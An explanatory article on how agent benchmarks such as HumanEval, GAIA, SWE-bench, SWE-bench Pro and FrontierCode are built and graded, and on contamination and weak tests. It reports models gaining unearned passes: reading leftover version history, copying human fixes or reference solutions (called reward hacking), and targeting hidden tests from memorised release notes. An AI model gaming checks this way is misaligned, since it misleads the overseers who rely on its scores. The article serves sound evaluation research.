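# Agent benchmarks: testing whether a language model completes a task

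## What an agent benchmark is

An agent benchmark is a standard set of tasks that tests whether a language model can complete them. A language model only produces text, so engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command or a mouse click, and software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop ends when the model stops or hits a limit. A grader then checks the work, usually marking it pass or fail. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes such tests as measuring whether a model can use tools "in a multi-turn feedback loop", and gives debugging software and finding security holes as examples.

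### An answer key and a booking database

Older tests of language models mostly have no loop. The best known is MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice exams that students found free online. A single prompt gives the question with four options and ends with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and a program compares the most likely letter with the answer key. Random guessing scores 25%, and the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. A test like this, with fixed questions and a key for the text answers, is called a static benchmark.

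Suppose an airline customer asks an agent to move a booking from Tuesday's flight to Thursday's. The *task* is that instruction and a condition for success. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts in, here a copy of the airline's database of flights and bookings. The *harness*, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It gives the model a prompt, tools for finding flights and changing bookings, and some memory, and it limits the number of steps. The *trajectory* is the full record of what the agent did and saw in one attempt. The *grader*, or verifier, is the program, model or person that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Careful builders also add a *reference solution*, a known correct way to complete the task, to prove that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct result.

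*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses flight booking as its example. An agent's closing message may not match the state of the database. For example, an agent asked to move a booking from Tuesday to Thursday might find the Thursday flight, send the change with the date in the wrong format, overlook the error message, and write the customer a warm, polished note confirming the new departure time. The database would still show Tuesday. In another attempt, the agent might call a tool that does not exist, try again, make the change, and reply "ok thu done". A grader that looks only at the replies would probably score the first attempt higher. A grader that looks up the booking would correctly pass only the second, because that is the attempt that changed the customer's flight.

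The arithmetic behind the headline number is simple. Each attempt leaves the environment in some final state s. The grader for task i is a function g_i that maps this state to 1 or 0, and over N tasks the benchmark score is

score = (1/N) × [g_1(s_1) + g_2(s_2) + … + g_N(s_N)],

which is just the share of tasks done. Evaluators who run each task several times average within the task first.

### What changes when the model acts

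Most of the difficulty is in g. An MMLU question has one correct letter, but the flight agent can search by date or by flight number, check the fare before or after, and still leave the customer with the correct booking. Anthropic advises builders to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody planned for. The advice makes sense, but it means the final check has to accept every good end state and reject every bad one.

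A grader can miss side effects. If an agent books a new Thursday seat but leaves the Tuesday booking in place, the customer pays twice, yet a grader that searches only for a Thursday booking would pass the attempt. Each attempt should also start from a clean copy of the environment, because changes made in one attempt can affect the next. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier attempts had left behind.

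Chance also affects scores more on an agent benchmark than on MMLU. MMLU's method takes the model's most likely answer letter, so a rerun gives nearly the same score. An agent makes many choices in a row, and because language models normally choose their words partly at random, one early difference can change the rest of the attempt. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) points out that a single mistake can ruin the entire sequence in tasks such as booking a flight. If each of 20 steps goes right 95% of the time and no mistake can be repaired, the agent finishes only about 36% of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so this estimate is pessimistic, but it explains why small gains in reliability per step can raise a benchmark score a lot.

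A score reflects both the model and the harness, and their effects are hard to separate afterwards. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents through the same benchmarks, tested OpenAI's o4-mini on 165 look-up questions for agents with web access. The model got 58.2% right for $73 with a low reasoning setting in one harness, and 55.8% for $185 with a high setting in a different harness. More reasoning should have helped, so the harness is the more likely cause of the lower score, but this is uncertain because both changed at once. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), by Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman, describes the same problem from the developer's side, in which teams see a composite score move by a few points and have no idea why.

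Cost is another difference. The most expensive run listed for the same 165 questions cost $1,686, or about ten dollars a question. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies, excluded agent tests from its best-practice document for automated tests. Much of the advice still applied to them, but agent reliability, scaffolding and the set-up of the sandbox (the sealed-off computer in which an agent works) needed separate treatment.

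### HumanEval and pass@k

In programming, researchers had begun to grade results instead of text before agents of this kind were common. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, alongside Codex, the OpenAI model family behind the GitHub Copilot coding assistant. Each problem gives the opening line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, such as returning the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The model writes the rest. A program then runs the code against unit tests, which feed in known inputs and check the outputs. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average.

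Until then, most researchers had scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference program. That fails for the same reason a text grader fails on the flight booking. Many different programs do the same thing, and a program one character away from the reference can be wrong. Chen and colleagues computed resemblance scores for all of the largest Codex model's solutions and found that, within a problem, the scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped heavily. They also wrote every problem by hand, because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to many existing exercises are posted. The presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in training data is called *contamination*. The team also built a sandbox for running the generated code, since running untrusted code is risky.

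HumanEval is still not an agent benchmark. The model writes once, sees no results and fixes nothing. What it contributed was a grader that runs the work, and a way to handle chance, called pass@k: the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. To estimate it, an evaluator makes n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

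where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success, so one minus it is the share with at least one. The benchmark score is the average over problems.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 3/10, the plain success rate. For k = 5 there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Computing 1 − 0.7⁵ from the 30% success rate instead gives 0.83, and Chen and colleagues prove that this simpler method gives estimates that are too low on average. They used 200 attempts per problem to keep the estimate steady. Their formula remains standard for code, and *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on teams of code-writing models, uses it unchanged.

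A high pass@k can mislead because it assumes that somebody can pick out the attempt that works. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. For a further-trained version, the hundred attempts included a correct program on 77.5% of problems. When the researchers instead chose one program per problem without running the tests, taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, it was correct on 44.5%. One success in a hundred tries is also little help to a customer who needs a flight changed. A stricter measure, pass^k, gives the chance that all k attempts succeed.

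### From practice web pages to general suites

The other ancestor of today's benchmarks is the simulated website. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) had agents complete web tasks with raw keyboard and mouse actions. The live web changes from day to day, which would make scores impossible to compare, so they recorded the traffic of real sites and replayed it offline. Later work often used the platform's small practice tasks, known as MiniWoB, which rarely required decisions across several pages.

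Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, went for something longer. They built a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products and collected 12,087 written shopping requests. One asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. The agent searches, opens product pages, chooses options and buys, and the grader scores the purchase:

reward = type match × (attributes met + options met + price met) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1).

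The sneaker request contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the color) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. A waterproof pair in the right color at 80 dollars but with hard soles scores 3/4. Any product that meets every requirement scores 1, even if it isn't the one the request's writer had in mind.

Yao and colleagues reported both the average reward, which gives partial credit, and the share of purchases that were fully right. A rule that pastes the request into the search box and buys the first result averaged 45.6 points out of 100 but got only 9.6% of purchases fully right. Their best trained model averaged 62.4 points and got 28.7% fully right. Skilled human shoppers averaged 82.1 points and got 59.6% fully right. A measured result for people on the same tasks is called a *human baseline*. Pass-or-fail scoring is closer to what a shopper cares about than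 partial credit, which makes weak agents look fairly competent.

The first broad suites for language-model agents came in 2023. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combined eight environments, including a Linux terminal, a database, a card game and the WebShop store, and tested 27 models in them. Like WebShop, AgentBench formally describes its tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model from the theory of decision-making. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the next state for each action, a reward and, in this version, instructions and observations. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of the state at any time, such as one page or the output of one command.

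A terminal task in AgentBench consists of an instruction, a packaged copy of an operating system, set-up scripts, and a chain of checking scripts. The evaluator starts the system and runs the set-up scripts. The agent then gets up to eight rounds of commands by default, and the attempt passes only if every checking script finishes without an error. The task may be to answer a question, such as how many users have unusual home folders, or to make a change, such as making a set of files read-only. For database tasks that insert or update records, the grader computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the table's contents, and compares it with the hash that the correct command would have produced. Any stray edit to that table changes the hash, so this grader would catch a leftover booking in the same table, but it would also fail a table that differed in some harmless way.

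GPT-4 led in six of the eight environments, scoring 78% on simulated household chores and 42.4% in the terminal. Over half of all attempts at the database tasks ended because the model broke the required reply format, and the test allowed no second try, so much of what AgentBench measured there was whether models followed formatting rules. Because the environments differ in difficulty, those with generally high scores, such as the web shop, would dominate a plain average, so Liu and colleagues divided each result by the average of the tested models before combining them. Researchers still use the suite. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), a study of models trained on records of agents at work, reports success rates for four AgentBench environments and scores that allow partial credit for two others.

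When *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) appeared a few months later, GPT-4 had already reached 86.4% on MMLU, which was approaching *saturation*, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models. Most test builders responded with questions that were harder for people, but *GAIA* has 466 questions that are easy for a patient person and tedious to answer. One asks for the actual enrollment in an acne trial listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health; the answer is 90. Harder ones require many such look-ups in sequence, sometimes with a picture or a spreadsheet attached. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. Each question took about two hours of human work, because two more people had to reach the same answer independently and only 68% of the drafts needed no correction. By October 2025, the best *GAIA* score on the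 *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was 64.8%, measured on the 165 questions whose answers are public.

GAIA is a borderline case of an agent benchmark. The agent has tools and needs many steps, but the grader only compares its final answer, which is a word, a number or a short list, with a key, almost character for character. The agent doesn't have to change anything in the world, and it never needs to do more on a website than click. Unlike changing a booking, answering a question can sometimes be done from memory. A model that remembers a fact gets the same credit as one that looked it up, and GPT-4 without any tools answered some of the web questions, mostly from memory.

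Mialon and colleagues also argued that GAIA is robust to the randomness of language models, since only the final answer counts and only one answer is right. This is true of the grading, but an agent may still not reach the right answer on every run. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats correctness on GAIA as random across runs, because agents use live search results and chain several steps of reasoning.

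### Task validity and outcome validity

A benchmark score is evidence of an ability only if the benchmark has both task validity and outcome validity. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) named these conditions in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, which audits ten popular benchmarks. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

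Anthropic's guide gives an example of each failure. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, found a task that required the agent to write a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. A capable agent could fail, so the task lacks validity. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, had an outcome failure: its grader expected 96.124991… and marked "96.12" wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. It scored 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults in the tasks and grading, and switched to a less restrictive harness.

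Both conditions can also fail in ways that let an agent pass when it shouldn't. The leftover version history that Claude read would let an agent pass without the skill being tested. HumanEval had only a few tests per problem and accepted some incorrect code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reran the benchmark with many more tests and found that scores fell by up to 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. Scores fell because the added tests rejected *unearned passes*, which are attempts that a grader accepts although the agent did not do the intended task.

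## SWE-bench and hidden tests

In HumanEval, a model writes one short function from scratch. Working programmers more often change a few lines in a large program that other people wrote. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on that kind of work, and it became the standard test of coding agents. Like HumanEval, it runs the code against unit tests, but it takes both the problems and the tests from real software projects.

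### How a fixed bug becomes a task

SWE-bench builds its tasks from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens a written report called an *issue*. A developer with a fix submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests. The maintainers, who look after the project's code, review the request and either merge it or ask for changes. After a merge, the project's history contains everything needed for a benchmark task: a description of the problem, the code before the fix, a fix that the maintainers accepted, and tests that can distinguish the old code from the fixed code.

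Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django, the algebra system SymPy and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They selected the merged requests that resolved an issue and edited test files, which left 11,407. They ran each request's tests twice, once on the old code and once with the human fix applied, and kept a request only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. Django supplies 850 of them and SymPy 386, so two projects make up more than half of the benchmark.

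The agent gets the text of the issue and the old code. An average issue runs to 195 words, and an average project has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, of which the human fix changed 33 lines in one or two files. The agent's edits form a *patch*. The grader applies the patch, adds the tests, which the agent never saw, and runs two groups of them. The *fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. The *pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after, so they check that the agent has broken nothing else. If F_i and P_i are these two groups for task i, the grader is

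g_i(s_i) = 1 if every test in F_i and P_i passes in the final state s_i, and 0 otherwise.

An average task has about 120 tests, and a single failure sinks the attempt.

On SWE-bench, the models of 2023 wrote a patch in one go from files picked out by a keyword search, rather than working as agents. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. The search was partly responsible for the low scores. In almost half of the tasks, it found none of the files that needed editing, even when it could return 27,000 tokens of code (a token is a word or part of one). But when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the human had edited, it still solved only 4.8%. By August 2024, the best agents had reached 20%.

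### SWE-bench Verified

Some of the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. One scikit-learn issue is about a function that accepts a `copy` setting but ignores it. The hidden test passes only if the code shows a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers chose, including version numbers. They chose it in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot read. An agent could sensibly read the issue as a request to make the setting work, do that, and still fail the test.

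To remove such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task that even one reviewer rated 2 or 3 on either measure. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% for these and other faults. It then built a set of 500 from the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many long ones as it could and choosing the rest at random. Even so, the reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 more than an hour.

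GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Easier tasks could explain some of the increase, so OpenAI also compared tasks of the same estimated difficulty. Scores were higher within each level, which suggests that removing unfair tasks raised the score more than removing hard ones did.

In the screening, reviewers had to rate every task on whether its tests reject good solutions, but they had only an optional comment field for reporting tests that accept bad ones.

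Evaluators have since had to make their own repairs. The research group Epoch AI says on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that it uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. It blocks network access and deletes all version history from after the issue, since that history contains the human fix. It had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks had errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

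### OpenAI's audit of the hardest tasks

SWE-bench Verified scores became a regular part of new model announcements. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It published the results in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

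The audit covered 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of all 138, the tests were too narrow and required details of the code that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behavior that the task description doesn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

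The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, though the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362. Even 16.4% is enough to explain the slowdown. An agent that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the best model's 80.9%.

A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. One of Pylint's tools, pyreverse, draws diagrams of the classes in a program. The issue reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds, and asks for `a : String` to appear in the diagram. The human fix happened to include a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, though the issue never mentions it. An agent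 that produces correct diagrams with a helper called anything else will fail, because the test file crashes while loading. Jimenez and colleagues had written a filter to drop any task whose tests call a function first named in the human fix, but the Pylint task got past it and past the three reviewers in 2024.

A SymPy task has tests that are too wide. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x that satisfy

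xⁿ ≡ a (mod p),

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is a solution, and the function left it out. The example in the issue is x⁵ ≡ 289 (mod 17). Since 289 is 17 × 17, the remainder is 0 and x = 0 works. The agent's task description covers this missing zero and nothing else. The pull request, however, closed three issues at once, and it also extended the function to moduli that are not prime. The hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

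### Contamination

A model can still pass a task like the Pylint one if it has memorized the human fix from training. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that is not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1, and the model had apparently learned this from the release notes. It added the parameter because it expected hidden tests to check for it.

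Contamination therefore distorts scores more when a task is badly specified. A good agent can solve a task without having seen the fix in training if the issue and the code contain everything it needs. But if the tests require a name that appears nowhere in the task, a model trained on the fix will outscore one that is better at programming but wasn't. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been exposed to in training.

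To test how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the fix for each task and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it. A separate judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce some material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, recited details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. But OpenAI published only a few examples and did not report how often models reproduced the material. A model that can recite a fix when questioned also may not rely on it when solving the task.

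Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, addressed both gaps. They tested four models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code, and noted when it gave correct details it hadn't yet seen. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual patch or tests. The researchers then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordering the code and rewriting some of it without changing what it does. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On tasks newer than the models, the same disguise left scores unchanged, so it doesn't seem to make the work impossible. Some of the drop probably comes from models being unable to use their general familiarity with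 famous libraries, which also helps agents in real work.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, counted a task as contaminated for a given model if the model could complete rare snippets from the project, a sign that it had trained on the project's code, and if that code already included the fix at the model's training cutoff. Removing such tasks lowered the success rates of the top ten entries by more than 20% on tasks of one to four hours, though this figure rests on little data because that group has at most 45 tasks to begin with. Across models, the loss fell from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models generalize better. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's conclusion, but both can be right, because a model that solves four tasks in five has little room to do worse on clean ones, and OpenAI was worried about the last few points,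 where most of the unfair tasks are.

When they built the benchmark, both Jimenez and colleagues and OpenAI recognized the risk that models had been trained on its tasks. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared models' results on issues from before that year with their results on later issues and found little difference for most models. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older issues and 4.23% of the newer ones. They found this reassuring, though with scores that low, a modest effect of memorization would have been hard to detect. OpenAI warned in 2024 that the internet text used to train models probably included the tasks.

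Developers have handled the problem differently. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Anthropic kept using SWE-bench Verified. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe how Anthropic searched for tasks the model seemed to have memorized and left them out of its headline numbers.

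### Wrong patches that pass

Weak tests raise scores, unlike narrow and wide tests, which lower them. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for weak tests. In one example, from the charting library Seaborn, a user wanted a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in its inputs x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes the gaps from x and y separately, then stops with an error if the two lists have different lengths. The patch passes the original test because the test data has gaps in both inputs and the lengths still match. But the function fails when only x has a gap, which is the sort of case the user had complained about.

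Yu and colleagues found tasks whose tests were too weak to catch wrong patches by having GPT-4o write extra tests, for about $1.60 a task. They ran the new tests on the human fix and on agents' patches that had already passed the original tests. When a patch behaved differently from the human fix, two experienced software testers decided whether the original tests had been too weak. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of the patches (15.7%) were wrong.

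The grader's program for reading test logs, which determines which tests passed, also garbled the names of tests whose log entries ran over two lines. This corrupted the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks, and fixing it exposed 79 wrong patches. In all, Yu and colleagues found 169 patches that had passed but should have failed, enough to change 11 of the 45 leaderboard positions.

The effect on individual scores was modest, with the leading agent dropping from 55.0% to 53.6%. But the method can only find errors on tasks that some agent had passed, and only where GPT-4o generated the right test, so more than 26 tasks probably have weak tests.

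An agent can also pass by copying. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that Aleithan and colleagues checked successful patches by hand in 2024 and found that, for 32.67% of them, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Those patches may be correct, but they are weak evidence that the agent could have found the solution itself. The patches came from a single agent running on GPT-4, so the share may differ for other agents.

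### Would a maintainer merge it?

A patch can fix the bug and pass every reasonable test but still be unwelcome to the project's developers, who will have to maintain it for years. It may duplicate existing code or ignore the project's conventions. Jimenez and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests alone were not enough, because model-written code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code.

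METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested whether project maintainers would accept patches that pass the hidden tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks as if deciding whether to merge them. GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from 3.5 Sonnet to 4.5 Sonnet, wrote the patches. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch, and METR told them to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

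To account for disagreement among reviewers, METR included 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, among the patches under review. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human fixes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks gets 50%. After this correction, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 34.9 points without it. With or without the correction, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

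Maintainers rejected patches for poor style, for breaking other code and, in some cases, for failing to fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, it passed them with code that the maintainers found badly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved the quality of the code.

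METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after review, and it thinks better prompting could remove many of the complaints. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that a project usually runs on new code. Acceptance seemed to be rising more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence was weaker when METR looked only at the best model of each period. An earlier METR comparison used its own staff as reviewers, with one model and 18 tasks. The human fixes for those tasks averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample, so the newer result is about small repairs.

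The maintainers also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches, the error that OpenAI's audit had found. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. This result is compatible with the audit because OpenAI studied tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are more common, and because METR's check was small.

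### FrontierCode

The newest model METR tested dates from 2025, and having maintainers read every patch is too slow for a benchmark that developers run on each new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to write down the maintainers' judgment in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers built from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours per task. Each task has a *rubric*, a list of criteria for marking the work. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer wouldn't merge a patch that fails them. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

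Several of the checks address known faults of SWE-bench. A language model can adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so a correct solution would no longer fail because `get_annotation` is missing. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. Other checks limit which files a patch may touch and how long it may be, and a language model grades qualities such as readability. To find weaknesses in the rubric, each task's author tries to write a bad solution that it accepts and a good one that it rejects.

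One task shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` writes, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. Another maintainer might have accepted the patch with a comment. METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of fixes that their own projects had merged, and when one maintainer writes the rubric, every patch is graded by that person's opinion.

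Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, by which Cognition means meeting unstated requirements that a good engineer would infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighboring part, the agent should fix both.

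This looks a lot like the wide tests that OpenAI counted as a flaw, except that here the agent could have known about the requirement. It can find the twin of a reported bug by reading the code, whereas nothing in an issue about a missing zero suggests that the function should also handle moduli that aren't prime. Whether a requirement is fair in this sense is again a matter of judgment, and outsiders can't easily check it because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Epoch AI labels its entry for the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, "Not enough info".

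Version 2.0 separates models far better than version 1.1. Eight models that scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

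## SWE-bench Pro and passes gained without solving the task

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and unfair tests, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained projects, including business software and developer tools. According to the paper, some tasks could take a professional hours or even days. Agents later passed many of the benchmark's tasks by finding and copying the human fix.

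### Legal barriers against contamination

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page describes three sets of tasks. The public set has 731 tasks from open-source projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release it on the same terms. Scale AI expects this legal risk to keep developers from training models on the code. The second set has 858 tasks from other copyleft projects, which Scale AI holds back for later checks. The third has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 start-ups.

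SWE-bench Pro uses the same grading as SWE-bench, but Scale AI had experts rewrite vague issues instead of discarding them. Each rewritten issue has a problem statement and a list of requirements, sometimes with the names that the tests expect. The average fix changes 107 lines in about four files, compared with 33 lines in SWE-bench.

Leading models that scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified did far worse on the public set of SWE-bench Pro, where GPT-5 scored 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 23.1%. Harder tasks probably explain only part of the drop. Scale AI ran some of its tests with a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, and GPT-5 later scored 41.8% with high reasoning effort, no cost cap and up to 250 turns.

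GPT-5's score fell from 23.1% on the public set to 14.9% on the private set, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. The drops could mean that the models had seen some of the public code in training, but the private set's start-up code may also just be harder, and with 276 tasks the smaller drop could be chance.

A license can discourage training on the code, but it doesn't stop an agent from looking up the answer during the test. The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, partly because agents copied solutions. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the code-editor company Cursor, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after seeing models copy solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds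 roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Copying also matters in training, because developers reward models for passing tasks like these. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a training run at the AI company Poolside in which a model's SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put a fairly small model at the top of the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way, and the team found that the model had been able to access the reference solutions.

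### How Scale AI audited passing attempts

In September 2026, Scale AI published *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, an audit of its own benchmark and four others. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing trajectories in 29 groups, each containing one model's attempts at one benchmark. They ignored failed attempts because they wanted to know whether the passes were deserved.

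A program first scans each trajectory for signs that the agent reached material it shouldn't have seen. A language model, the primary judge, then reads the trajectory along with these warnings, the grader's output and the submitted work. It gives the pass one of three labels:

- *Legitimate* means that the solution reflects the ability being tested. This is the default.
- *Unearned* means that it does not, but that the evidence of deliberate exploitation is insufficient.
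- *Unearned violation* means that the trajectory shows a specific way around the task or a misrepresentation of the work, shows that the agent chose it knowingly, and shows that it affected the grade or was meant to.

A second judge then tries to overturn the label. If the first judge labeled the pass legitimate, the second looks for a violation without being shown that verdict. If the first judge labeled it unearned, the second is given the verdict and the reasons and tests whether the evidence holds up. When the two disagree, another model decides. Disagreements changed the result in 7.9% of cases.

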